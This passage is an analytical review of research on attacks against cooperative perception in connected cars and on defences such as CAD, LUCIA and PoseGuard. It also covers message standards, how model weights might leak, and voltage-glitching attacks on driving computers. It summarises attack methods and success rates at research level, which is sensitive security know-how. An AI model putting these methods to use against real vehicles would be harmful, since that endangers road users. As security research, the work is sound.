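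### The test at Mcity

Zhang and colleagues also collected data at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan. They equipped three Lincoln MKZ cars with LiDAR, precise satellite positioning and V2X radios, and used other vehicles as targets. They recorded eight scenarios, four for attacks that add an object and four for attacks that hide one. They then used the recordings to emulate the data sharing, the attacks and the response of a victim vehicle controlled by Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The experiment therefore used real sensor data, but the attacks did not cause any real car to brake or crash.

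In one scenario, the victim turned right at a green light while the attacker waited on another road, more than 30 metres away. With early fusion, the attacker was too far away to place a convincing car directly in front of the victim, so she added a moving car whose path would cross the victim's. The fake car appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way. With intermediate fusion, the attacker could place an obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of the frames.

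In another scenario, the victim pulls out of a parking space while a car approaches from behind. The early-fusion attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five. By then it was too late to stop, and Apollo reported a collision. The intermediate-fusion attack hid the car in 96% of the frames.

These examples are more informative than the average success rates because they show that an attack does not have to work in every frame. But the group designed these scenarios to be dangerous, so they do not indicate how often an attacker would find such an opportunity in traffic.

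### Looking for contradictions

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), which uses the occupancy maps described earlier. Each car derives its map from its own LiDAR points, without the shared detector. The maps are small, around 10 kilobytes, and include object motion so that a receiver can align maps from slightly different times.

The receiver first compares the maps with one another. If one car marks a place as free and another marks it as occupied, the receiver treats the place as unknown unless its own sensors can show which is right. It then compares the merged map with the list of detected objects. A detected car in an area marked as free suggests an added object, while an occupied area on the road with no detected object suggests a hidden one. The receiver ignores contradictions that cover less than a certain area, because maps from honest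 vehicles never match perfectly.

According to the abstract, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. In the detailed results, it detects 81% to 84% of the group's own attacks, with false positive rates between 2.0% and 5.6%. The difference may come from the choice of thresholds. In every scenario in the Mcity data, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

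Wang, Muller and colleagues criticize CAD, writing that it detects only around 40% of attacks that hide objects. Zhang and colleagues do report rates of 38.0% and 42.5%, but these cover the whole scene and include objects that the system missed without any attack, many of them beyond the range of the occupancy maps. At the attacked location, the rates are above 80%. The criticism is fairer to CAD as a general safety monitor than as an attack detector.

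An attacker who knows about CAD will also falsify her occupancy map. She can make it agree with her false objects, or contradict honest maps in many places so that the receiver has to treat those places as unknown, which is another form of false free space. The victim always keeps its own map, which limits the damage. With that map alone, it still found 70% to 78% of added objects but only 24% to 29% of hidden ones, again counted over the whole scene.

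CAD also works less well on small objects, since a false pedestrian creates a much smaller contradiction than a false car. The false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians. CAD only raises an alarm, so the victim vehicle still has to determine which version of the scene to use.

### How one car gets most of the weight

Zhang and colleagues design their perturbations to remain effective after fusion, whereas SOMBRA, an attack by Wang, Muller and colleagues, targets the fusion step itself. It exploits attention, the mechanism many systems use to weight each car's feature map at each location.

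The result at a location is a weighted average,

$$\tilde{X} = \sum_j \alpha_j X_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

where $X_j$ is the contribution of car $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Suppose only the victim and the attacker contribute, both have the value 2 at some location, and the network reports an object if the average is above 1.5. The attacker lowers her value by 1. If her weight is 0.3, the change counts as −0.3, the average is 1.7 and the network still reports the object. If her weight is 0.95, the same change counts as −0.95, the average falls to 1.05 and the object disappears.

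The network calculates the weights by comparing the victim's feature map at each location with that of every participant, and it gives closer matches more weight. The attacker has a recent copy of the victim's feature map, so she can alter her own to match it more closely. SOMBRA searches for a perturbation that does this and also makes the location look empty. Because the weights add up to 1, increasing the attacker's weight reduces the weight of the honest cars, including the victim.

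Wang, Muller and colleagues estimate the attacker's weight as

$$\alpha_a \approx \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of cars and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the perturbation raises her match score. They present this as an upper bound, but the derivation assumes that all cars start with about the same score, so it is better read as an approximation. Among four cars, an attacker with $\Delta = 0$ has a weight of 0.25. With $\Delta = 3$, her weight is 0.87. Among 50 cars, the same $\Delta$ gives her only 0.29, but $\Delta = 5$ gives her 0.75. Additional honest cars dilute her influence slowly, while a better match increases it exponentially.

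The group tested four fusion methods on OPV2V. As a baseline, they used the objective from earlier attacks, which rewards hiding objects but not gaining weight in the fusion. The first two result columns concern a single object that the victim could detect with its own LiDAR. The last column gives the share of frames in which the victim detected nothing.

| Fusion method | One object, earlier objective | One object, SOMBRA | All objects, SOMBRA |
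|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| CoAlign | 1.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Where2comm | 2.6% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| V2VAM | 99.8% | 97.4% | 100% |

The headline 99% figure applies to AttFusion and CoAlign for a single object, but not to Where2comm. V2VAM already had no defence against the earlier objective, because it adds the strongest signal from any participant to the fused map. A single car can therefore dominate the result without first gaining attention.

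The low figures in the first column come from a harder test than the 99.3% that Zhang and colleagues report for hiding cars. The attacker here receives only the victim's messages, and an attack counts as a success only if it creates no more than two false objects. Zhang and colleagues also allow any perturbation within the normal range of feature values, arguing that the values have no obvious meaning that a check could use. Wang, Muller and colleagues consider large perturbations unrealistic and report that SOMBRA needs only about a hundredth of the perturbation strength. Whether large perturbations are realistic depends on the checks that receivers will run.

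SOMBRA usually has little effect on the detection of objects it doesn't target. With AttFusion, AP was 0.90 during an attack on a single object, compared with 0.91 without an attack. With Where2comm, however, AP fell to 0.20, which a victim would probably notice.

Wang, Muller and colleagues also simulated a traffic jam with 50 connected cars. Under attack, CoAlign and V2VAM lost every object, AttFusion lost 99% and Where2comm lost 71%. But AttFusion missed 40% of the objects in this scene even without an attack, and the group acknowledges that current radio standards could not carry the amount of data this scenario requires.

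All these tests use one attacker and simulated sensor data. The group ran the calculations on a test car's computer, where preparing a perturbation took about 51 milliseconds per frame, but they did not drive the car through traffic with the attack running. They also found that perturbations computed for one fusion method often work on another.

### Giving less weight to the odd one out

LUCIA, the defence that Wang, Muller and colleagues developed alongside SOMBRA, corrects the weights before the fusion step. The victim reduces each feature map to a coarse version, measures how far it differs from all the others, and assigns each car a trust score between 0 and 1:

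$$T_i = 1 - \text{softmax}(d_1, \ldots, d_N)_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the sum of the differences between car $i$ and all the other cars. The softmax function turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, with a disproportionately large share going to the largest sum. If three cars have sums of 11, 12 and 20, the third car's share is almost 1 and its trust score is about 0.0005, while the other two cars' trust scores stay close to 1. The victim multiplies the attention weights by these scores and rescales the results to add up to 1.

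LUCIA takes about a millisecond and needs no extra messages or training. The group compared it with ROBOSAC, an earlier defence that repeatedly runs the detector with random subsets of the participants until the result is close enough to what the victim detects alone. ROBOSAC took 0.3 to 1 second per frame, too long for a car in motion.

The next table shows how often the victim still detected the object that SOMBRA tried to hide.

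| Fusion method | In the victim's view | Outside the victim's view | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 94.0% | 52.8% | 86.7% |
| CoAlign | 94.9% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Where2comm | 94.7% | 71.9% | 90.4% |
| V2VAM | 85.9% | 37.7% | 55.7% |

In the adaptive attack in the last column, the attacker had the victim's exact feature map for the current frame, which a real insider would not have in time. She sent a copy with a very small perturbation so she would appear to agree with the victim. LUCIA still assigned her almost no trust in most cases. According to the introduction, success rates against adaptive attacks are above 90%, but in the detailed results only Where2comm reaches that level. When the adaptive attacker tried to hide every object, V2VAM lost 52% of them and the other methods lost less than 9%.

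LUCIA treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. With only two cars, both get the same score because each differs from the other by the same amount, so the scores can't show which one is dishonest. With more cars, an honest one with an unusual view may look dishonest. The evaluation included neither several attackers working together nor real sensor data.

### Delaying the list of objects

SOMBRA and the attacks before it falsify the victim's list of objects. CP-FREEZER, by Wang, Song and colleagues, delays the list by adding computation to non-maximum suppression.

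The filter compares boxes in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes. Fifty boxes form 1,225 pairs, while 1,000 boxes form 499,500, about 400 times as many. CP-FREEZER therefore searches for a perturbation that makes the victim's network propose as many boxes as possible. The boxes need confidence scores high enough to enter the filter, and they must be small and scattered enough that the filter cannot quickly discard them as duplicates.

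With AttFusion, the average number of proposed boxes rose from 44 to 1,236. The group also measured processing times on its test car's computer. It counts an attack as successful if the attack delays the result beyond 1.5 seconds, a threshold taken from research on collision risk.

| Fusion method | Normal | Under attack | Success on the test car's computer | Success on a faster graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
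| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 0.6% |

The main claim, a 100% success rate, holds for CoAlign. At 15 metres per second, a car travels about 45 metres in three seconds. On the faster card, an RTX 4090, delays for three of the four methods almost never exceeded 1.5 seconds, but even the shortest average delay was 0.48 seconds, or almost five LiDAR frames.

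Defences that inspect the detected objects do not prevent the slowdown, because they have to wait for the detector to list those objects. ROBOSAC increased the delay because it runs the slowed detector several times. With AttFusion, the slowdown grew from 81-fold to 778-fold. Limiting the number of boxes helped somewhat, but the system could still be up to 20 times slower, and a strict limit may discard real objects in heavy traffic.

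Wang, Song and colleagues measured public research software with simulated input. A carmaker could set a deadline after which the car abandons the shared data and falls back on its own sensors. The attacker would then deny the victim the benefit of cooperation, but the car could still perceive its surroundings. This would work only if the car had enough computing power to run its own detection in parallel.

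### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that adding or hiding objects produces the large errors that defences look for. Their attack, PosePert, instead changes the perceived position or orientation of a car that the victim can clearly see, keeping the false position within 0.5 metres of the true one.

The danger comes from the software that follows detection. Suppose a car drives alongside the victim in the next lane, and the attacker shifts it towards the victim by 0.1 metres in one frame, 0.3 in the next and 0.5 in the third. At ten frames per second, it seems to move sideways at

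$$\frac{0.2\ \text{m}}{0.1\ \text{s}} = 2\ \text{m/s.}$$

If the victim's prediction software extrapolated this motion, it would place the car 4 metres to the side two seconds later, more than the width of a typical lane. The victim might brake for a lane change that isn't happening. In the opposite attack, a car really is moving into the victim's lane, but the attacker makes it appear farther from that lane, so the victim reacts too late.

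CAD is unlikely to detect PosePert. If a 4-metre-long car appears 0.5 metres too far to one side, its false box covers 2 square metres of free road, while CAD's threshold in these tests is about 2.7 square metres. LUCIA compares entire feature maps, and PosePert changes only a tiny part of one, so the average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect the weights.

Such a precise shift is difficult in intermediate fusion because honest cars keep reporting the true position. The attacker also cannot simply hide the car and add another beside it, because the two positions overlap and the changes work against each other. Zhang, Zhang and Mao simulate LiDAR points for the car in its false position and strengthen the resulting features. A small neural network, trained in advance with the perception model, then corrects these features. The computation fits into the time between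 two frames and needs no feature maps from other cars.

In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected box overlapped the intended one by more than half in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. The group then applied the attack over several frames in scenes from OPV2V and from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles. In 25% to 50% of these scenes, the predicted path of the shifted car came dangerously close to the victim.

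In further tests, a complete simulated driving system that could react to the false data braked without cause in nine of 12 scenes (75%). The opposite version of the attack increased the collision risk in four of ten scenes (40%). These samples are small, and the evidence for driving errors comes from the simulations rather than the recordings. But the simulations test whether a false detection changes what the car does, which single-frame success rates don't measure.

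Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. The group's defence, PoseGuard, first selects objects that could affect the victim's route and for which the shared result differs from the victim's own detection. It then compares the participants' feature maps only around those objects, so the rest of the scene doesn't dilute the differences an attack causes. It detected 58% to 84% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker can weaken her changes to evade it, but then the car is less likely to move where she wants it.

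### Why the most useful data is the hardest to check

PoseGuard can compare the shared result with the victim's own detection because PosePert targets cars the victim can see. But the victim most needs reports about places it cannot see, where it has no detections of its own to compare them with.

| Who can see the place | What the report adds for the victim | What can contradict a false report |
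|---|---|---|
| The victim and the sender | Little, perhaps a better view | The victim's own sensors |
| The sender and another honest car | An object the victim would miss | The other car's data |
| Only the sender | An object everyone else would miss | Nothing until another car gets a view |

A pedestrian in front of a parked van may be visible only to a car in the opposite lane. A rule that requires a second vehicle to confirm each detection would then reject that car's true and urgent warning. Without the rule, an insider in that car could report pedestrians who don't exist or fail to report a real one.

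Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CAD works only if an honest car observes the place under attack. They consider this a minor gap because the honest cars in their simulations could together see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. Zhang, Zhang and Mao add that blind spots tend to be far from the victim. In a typical example of an earlier attack aimed at blind spots, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away, where it is less likely to affect driving.

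Both arguments are reasonable for scenes with several connected cars, but weaker for the first years of such a system, when the victim and the attacker may be the only participants on a street. A percentage of area is also a poor measure of risk, since the space in front of a parked van is tiny but is where a pedestrian might step out.

LUCIA's results show the same problem. With LUCIA in place, the victim detected 86% to 95% of the targets in its own view, but only 38% to 72% of those outside it. Wang, Muller and colleagues report that LUCIA identified the attacker reliably in both situations. But a victim that ignores the attacker's car also loses that car's truthful observations, and some of the targets may have been visible only from that car.

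A receiver could respond to an unconfirmed report by slowing down until it can see the area itself. That would limit the harm from an invented pedestrian, though an attacker could still obstruct traffic by triggering these slowdowns. Slowing down would not help if the attacker hid a real pedestrian, because the receiver would get no report to respond to.

### Making an honest car look compromised

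CAD and LUCIA both assume that a car whose data contradicts the other cars' data is faulty or dishonest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this assumption against the defences in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. Their attacker is an outsider who controls no participating car and sends no messages.

The attacker places a physical object on or beside the road that a LiDAR detector recognises from some directions but not from others. One design is a hollow structure with parallel panels, which lets most laser beams pass through along the panels but reflects them like a solid object from the side. The honest car she wants to discredit approaches along the panels and reports nothing there, while the other cars see the object from the side and report it. The defence then finds that one car disagrees with the rest and reduces that car's influence or excludes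 it.

Every message in this attack is honest and carries a valid signature. If the cars also reported the contradiction to a misbehaviour authority, the evidence would implicate the wrong vehicle. Ansari and colleagues warned that a car whose sensors had been deliberately blinded could be wrongly blamed in the same way. Here the sensors work normally, but the defence misinterprets a real difference in viewpoint.

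Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the perception model, the defence and its thresholds when she designs the object. Once the object is in place, she only has to observe the road and the approximate positions of the cars.

In tests on OPV2V and V2X-Real with four defences, including CAD and LUCIA, the targeted car lost trust in up to 88% of scenarios. AP fell by up to 6 percentage points, or 13 when the attacker could choose favourable scenes. The fall is modest because the other cars continue to share data, but excluding a car can matter a great deal if it was the only one that could see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues also built full-size prototypes and smaller 3D-printed models and recorded them with a real LiDAR. The recordings confirm that the objects look different from different directions, but they do not test the whole attack in traffic.

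According to the group, a defence of this kind has to react to small contradictions to detect a subtle insider attack such as PosePert, but the more sensitive it is, the more easily an outsider can make it penalise an honest car, as in the trust-poisoning attack.

As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that each car check its own perception for doubtful areas and mark them in its messages, so receivers ignore those areas when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%. But the marks are also shared data, so an insider could presumably mark the area she is falsifying.

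## Do shared standards reveal the perception model?

SOMBRA and PosePert both rely on gradients from the victim's perception model. Wang, Muller and colleagues assume that an attacker has this model. Their first reason is that manufacturers may share or align their models so that their cars can cooperate, which would make the models "widely known/accessible". In support, they cite HEAL, a framework for cars with different sensors and models, which Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*.

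Manufacturers could share a message format, a common feature space, or the model weights themselves. A message format specifies which fields a message contains and how to encode them. A common feature space defines what the numbers in a feature map mean, so that one car's network can use another car's map. A manufacturer can publish a format without revealing any weights, but it is hard to define a feature space without sharing at least part of a network.

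### What a Collective Perception Message contains

The European format is public. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) describes every field of a CPM, and anyone can download the machine-readable definitions from ETSI's repository *CPM TS 103 324*.

| Part of the message | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Protocol version, message type and the sender's temporary ID |
| Management | Reference time and the sender's position |
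| Sender | For a car, its orientation and any trailers that carry sensors; for a roadside unit, an optional reference to a road map |
| Sensors | The type of each sensor, the area it covers and, optionally, how reliably it detects objects and free space there |
| Perception regions | Areas where the sender perceives more or less than its sensor description suggests |
| Objects | The position and measurement time of each object; optionally its speed, acceleration, orientation, size, class and perception quality |

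Free space isn't listed directly in the message, so the receiver calculates it from the area a sensor covers, tracing lines from the sensor past each reported object. The area behind an object counts as hidden unless the sender states otherwise. Where the sensor has a clear view and the sender reports no object, the receiver can treat the road as free, with the confidence that the sender declares.

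The optional perception quality comes closest to revealing the detector's internal results. It is a whole number from 0 to 15, which the sender calculates as

$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{w_d r_d + w_c r_c + w_a r_a}{w_d + w_c + w_a} \right\rfloor$$

where $r_d$ rates how consistently the sensor has detected the object, $r_c$ rates the detector's confidence, $r_a$ rates how long the sender has known the object, and the $w$s are weights in the ordinary sense of an average. Suppose the three ratings are 14, 12 and 8 and count equally. The average is 11.3, so the message contains an 11. Many other combinations would also give 11, and so would many different detectors.

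Someone who collected thousands of these messages could learn how a car's perception behaves, for example how close a pedestrian usually has to be before the car reports her. Even this would be difficult, because a car may not report every object it detects. ETSI lets a sender choose its own rules for which objects to include, and under the standard rules a car can leave out a vehicle it has recently reported if the vehicle's position, speed and direction have barely changed.

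The sensor description may be more useful to an attacker. A particular combination of sensor types and ranges could identify a car's make, so the attacker would know which car to buy and examine. ETSI treats such patterns as a privacy problem. When a car changes its pseudonym, it has to report all objects as new, and it may give its sensors new IDs and omit their description for a while.

The CPM format doesn't require a neural network, so a car that detected objects by radar and hand-written rules could send valid CPMs. The certificate only confirms that the sender may send CPMs and doesn't identify its perception software. An insider can therefore use the public format to add a false box to a list of objects, but she can't get from it the gradients for an attack on feature maps.

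### American and Chinese standards

The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), or J3224, defines a message for describing detected objects. The US Federal Highway Administration is studying how this message could help protect pedestrians and cyclists at junctions with traffic lights. China's CSAE 157 standard has a similar message for detected road users and obstacles. All three are late-fusion formats.

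SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (J3295, 2025) has a broader scope. It classifies the types of data that vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and infrastructure could share, and the applications each type would support. Its public summary doesn't mention feature maps or neural networks. Even if the full text discussed feature maps, J3295 is an information report, not a technical standard, so it would not oblige manufacturers to adopt a common feature space.

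ETSI has left room for new kinds of content in later versions of the CPM, but a feature map would be too large because each CPM has to fit into a single radio packet. The feature maps in HEAL cover a grid of 256 by 128 cells with 64 numbers per cell, or about 2.1 million numbers. Even the strongest compression that Lu and colleagues report, a factor of 32, leaves about 65,000 numbers, far more than a packet can carry.

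### Why feature maps require more agreement

Suppose two networks each describe a location with two numbers. In network A, the first number rises when there is a car and the second when there is a wall. Network B reverses the order, so for a parked car it produces 0.1 and 0.9, which A would interpret as a wall. A human could spot and fix this mix-up, but in a real feature map most of the 64 numbers have no meaning anyone could name.

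Manufacturers need more than a shared architecture for their feature maps to match. As *PEARL* points out, the same architecture trained on different data ends up with different weights, and therefore different feature maps.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation with four types of car, two with LiDAR and two with cameras. A LiDAR car on its own reached an AP@0.7 of 0.606. When it combined its feature maps with those of the other types without aligning them, AP was between 0.578 and 0.662, depending on the rest of the design, so in the worst case cooperation was slightly worse than no cooperation. With alignment, AP rose to between 0.732 and 0.813.

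A standards body could easily specify the size of each cell in a feature map and how many values it holds. But the meaning of those values comes from training, and a written definition can't fully capture it. The body would probably have to distribute a reference network, or part of one, so that manufacturers could train their own networks to match. A standard for feature maps is therefore much more likely to reveal model weights than a standard for object lists.

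If cars all use the same perception model, an attacker who extracts it from one car knows the model used in all of them. This might affect one manufacturer's cars, or several makes that use the same supplier's software.

Such a leak would also be hard to repair. An authority can revoke one car's certificates without affecting other cars, but a leaked model has to be replaced with a newly trained one, whose feature maps may not match the old ones. If they don't match, the cars would have to switch at about the same time or lose the ability to cooperate until they had all received the update.

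### What HEAL keeps private

HEAL divides the model between manufacturers. A first group of identical cars trains a complete network, consisting of an encoder, which turns sensor data into feature maps, and a back end, which fuses the maps and detects objects. These correspond to $f$ and $g$ in the fusion formula. A new manufacturer then trains only its own encoder, $f_n$, to work with the existing back end:

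$$\min_{f_n} L\big(g^*(f_n(O)),\ Y\big)$$

Here $O$ is the new car's sensor data, $Y$ is the list of objects that are really there, and $L$ measures the detection error. The asterisk means the back end stays fixed. The manufacturer uses the gradients of $g^*$ to train the encoder to produce feature maps that the back end can process.

The manufacturer can do this on its own computers with data from single cars, and it doesn't have to share its encoder or recordings. Training took about three hours per new type on two graphics cards. Training all four types jointly with an earlier method, HM-ViT, took more than a day, and joint training has to start again whenever another type joins.

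Lu and colleagues say that keeping the encoder secret benefits car companies that worry about disclosing their models. This seems reasonable for the encoder, because other participants receive only its feature maps. However, the new manufacturer needs the back end's weights for training, and every car in the alliance uses the same back end on the road.

The back end is the more useful half to an attacker, because she needs the gradients of $g$ but not those of $f$. Suppose the back end averages one number from the victim and one from the attacker, then multiplies the result by 3 to get a score. If the attacker lowers her number by 0.4, the score falls by 0.6, whichever encoder produced the victim's number. In a real back end, the effect would also depend on the victim's number, but the attacker receives that number by radio, one frame late.

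HEAL thus distributes the half of the model that an attacker needs, the back end, and hides only the half she can do without. This follows from the design, but Lu and colleagues did not test attacks. They tested accuracy, the resources needed for training, position errors and compression. An attacker would still have to obtain the back end's weights from a car or from one of the manufacturers.

HEAL therefore only partly supports the claim by Wang, Muller and colleagues. If manufacturers adopted it, each would know the shared back end, and an insider in any participating car might be able to obtain it. The encoders would remain private, and the back end could still be kept from the public. HEAL is also a research proposal, which Lu and colleagues tested on simulated data and on recordings from a real vehicle and a roadside unit. It shows how companies could align their models but provides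 no evidence that they do.

### Translating between models

Another approach leaves each manufacturer's model unchanged and adds an interpreter that translates one car's feature maps for another. Armin Maleki and Hayder Radha of Michigan State University proposed three such systems, Faster-HEAL, HeteroPROMPT and PEARL.

Maleki and Radha (2026), in *Faster-HEAL*, object that HEAL makes manufacturers retrain their encoders, which is expensive and may worsen a car's detection when it drives without partners. They also write that retraining threatens privacy. The privacy objection is less convincing, because HEAL lets the encoder's owner do the retraining. It would apply if an outside company or the receiving car's manufacturer did the retraining.

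In Faster-HEAL, the receiving side trains an interpreter for each type of sender, while the sender's encoder stays as it is. The interpreter calculates

$$F'' = a(F) + P$$

where $F$ is the sender's feature map, $a$ is a small network that adjusts its dimensions, and $P$ is a grid of learned corrections. To avoid training a separate correction for every number in the map, the system builds $P$ from three much smaller tables. For a map of 64 by 128 by 256 numbers, a full grid would have about 2.1 million corrections. With ten rows in each table, 4,480 numbers are enough to generate it.

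The fusion layers and the detection head stay with the receiving car's manufacturer, so joining the group reveals less than it does in HEAL. But each sender still transmits a type ID that indicates its sensor and encoder, and the receiver sends back the matching network $a$, which the sender applies before transmission. An insider would therefore receive a small part of the victim's interpreter, which might help her work out what kind of feature map the victim expects but would not give her the gradients of the back end.

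*HETEROPROMPT* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) avoids the type ID. The receiving car compresses the incoming feature map and passes it to a classifier. The classifier identifies the sender's combination of sensors and perception model, then selects the right interpreter. According to the paper, the classifier is correct more than 99.99% of the time.

This result is good for compatibility but a problem for confidentiality. If a receiver can recognise the type of model from a feature map almost every time, removing the label does not keep the type secret. An insider with enough examples of each type could presumably train a similar classifier, identify the victim's model type and choose a suitable surrogate model, although knowing the type would not give her the weights.

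PEARL also works without a label. The receiving car tries all its stored interpreters on the incoming map and selects the one whose output is most similar to the car's own features. This comparison takes 1.67 milliseconds on average and improved AP by about 8% over random selection. The interpreters used for the comparison learn to remove traces of the sender's model type, but they do so in the receiving car, after the feature map has been transmitted. An insider who receives the map can therefore still look for those traces.

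### What "privacy-preserving" means here

All three papers by Maleki and Radha describe their systems as protecting privacy. PEARL defines this as protecting proprietary information, such as a car's sensor types, detection model and model parameters. Privacy in this sense means that manufacturers don't have to disclose these details to cooperate, which is a much weaker claim than saying that an attacker can't discover them.

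The argument for confidentiality is that the encoder's weights never leave the car, so another participant can't simply copy them. But the cars do transmit feature maps, which are the encoder's output, and HeteroPROMPT's classifier shows that these maps contain information about the model that produced them. The three papers' main results concern accuracy, speed, bandwidth and the resources needed for training. In PEARL, "adversarial" training means that two parts of a system train against each other, not that someone attacks the system.

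Researchers could test the stronger promise by giving an attacker the feature maps that a participant normally receives and measuring how closely she can reproduce the sender's encoder. They would also have to test what she could learn about the back end, for instance by sending altered maps and observing the victim's behaviour, because the system can be easy to attack even if the encoder remains secret.

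Interpreters create one obstacle for an insider. In HeteroPROMPT and PEARL, the victim translates the insider's feature map before fusing it, so the insider would need the gradients of both the interpreter and the back end to compute her attack. If she has neither, she has to compute the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume for heterogeneous systems.

*INTACT* (2026) goes further by removing the need for a compatible feature map of the whole scene. The receiving car sends queries about particular places, gets local answers and limits how much they can change its own feature map. Manufacturers would have less to agree on, but they would still need a common format for queries and answers. The queries might also create a new leak by showing other participants where the receiver wants more information. An insider could use that to choose where to place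 a false object.

### Public research models

In published experiments, the attacker often has the model because researchers have put it online. Xu and colleagues released OpenCOOD, a software framework for use with OPV2V. It includes several fusion methods and checkpoints, which are files containing the weights of trained models. Lu and colleagues also published the code for HEAL. Wang, Muller and colleagues released the code for SOMBRA and LUCIA as *USENIX Security 25' Cycle2-592-Attention-Exploit-Artifact-Evaluation* (2025), with directions for downloading the dataset and models.

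Public models let other researchers repeat an attack and test defences against it. They also make it easy to assume that an attacker has white-box access, since anyone can download them. The model in a production car may not be available in the same way. Even if a manufacturer used a published architecture, it would probably train the network on its own data and for its own sensors, so the weights would differ.

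A manufacturer that started from a public checkpoint and changed it only slightly would be easier to attack, because the public version might serve as a good surrogate model. An attacker could prepare the attack without physical access to a car.

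## Can the model be read out of a vehicle's hardware or software?

Wang, Muller and colleagues also argue for assuming a white-box attacker because, even if the victim's model is not public, someone could reverse-engineer it from captured hardware, software updates or diagnostic interfaces. They cite two works in support. Roderick Currie's 2017 study is about manipulating a car through its CAN bus, the wiring that carries short messages between its control units. Carsten Maple and colleagues (2019) propose a reference architecture for analysing where a connected car is open to attack. Both works concern access to a car's electronics, so they only weakly support the claim that someone can recover a neural network.

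The CAN bus is an especially unlikely place to find the model, because its messages are short and even a small image-recognition network has millions of weights. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a car whose steering message is four bytes long and holds the steering angle, a control type, a counter and a checksum.

Better evidence comes from researchers who have broken into driving computers or measured the chips that run neural networks. Depending on the method, an attacker might get the model's files, the ability to run the model, or its weights in readable form. She needs readable weights to compute gradients directly.

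### Model files in a car's software

Tencent Keen Security Lab studied the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The researchers had full administrator rights on the computer, and they had shown in earlier work how to gain such rights remotely over the mobile network or Wi-Fi. Tesla has since fixed the flaws.

Tesla had not encrypted the computer's software image, so the researchers could examine its programs. They found a file describing the layers of the network that detects rain on the windscreen. They also published the architecture of the much larger network that processes images from the main cameras. They were surprised to find that it handles most perception tasks at once.

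However, the researchers did not obtain usable weights. To make the network faster, Tesla had converted its calculations from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers and compiled some custom layers into machine code for the graphics processor. The researchers therefore treated the whole network as a black box. The weights were presumably somewhere in the files, since the network can't run without them, but decoding them would have taken much more work.

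The conversion to integers also makes it harder to compute useful gradients. If the network rounds both 2.3 and 2.4 to 2, a small change in the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. An attacker who had decoded the weights would probably have to rebuild the network with floating-point numbers before using it to compute a perturbation.

The researchers could still run the network. They replaced the camera image with one of their own and read the resulting rain score, which took at least one second per attempt. A camera image in this car had 1,280 by 960 pixels, so estimating the gradient by changing one pixel at a time would have taken

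$$1{,}280 \times 960 \times 1\ \text{s} = 1{,}228{,}800\ \text{s},$$

or about 14 days. They chose a faster search that starts with 50 random changes to the image and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far. It raised the rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started although the windscreen was dry. To a human, the altered image looked almost the same as the original.

This experiment on a production car shows that an attacker can manipulate a network without reading its weights. But the rain detector has a very simple output, and the researchers had no time limit. An insider who wants to hide a particular car from a victim has a harder goal and far less time.

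### Breaking into the computer as it starts

A computer with secure boot checks each program's signature before starting it, so it should run only the manufacturer's software. In a voltage glitching attack, the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage at the right moment, which can make the processor accept software it should reject. She has to open the computer and connect equipment to its circuit board, so she needs a car or the computer from one.

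Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used this method on the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip found in earlier Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. They reactivated a hidden start-up program that is meant only for the manufacturer's own tests and disabled in the chips it sells, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges. They extracted this program and the keys that decrypt later start-up stages, but not a neural network. They also warn that an attacker could use a hardware implant to bypass the chip's protection during normal operation, which could give a car's owner lasting control over the car's software.

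Tesla switched to its own chips and encrypted the computer's storage with Hardware 3, introduced in 2019. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin still gained full control of an Autopilot computer by voltage glitching, as described in their talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023). They could extract any code and user data, as well as the unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. They mentioned machine-learning models among the things Tesla's protection is meant to hide from competitors, but did not claim to have recovered any weights.

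Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, describe the same kind of attack on Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. Their equipment included a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap microcontroller board, and some standard electronic parts. They had to remove more components from the circuit board than on Hardware 3 but found no new countermeasures. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds. A low success rate therefore gives little protection if the attacker can restart the computer as often as she likes.

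### Encrypted weights and an exposed key

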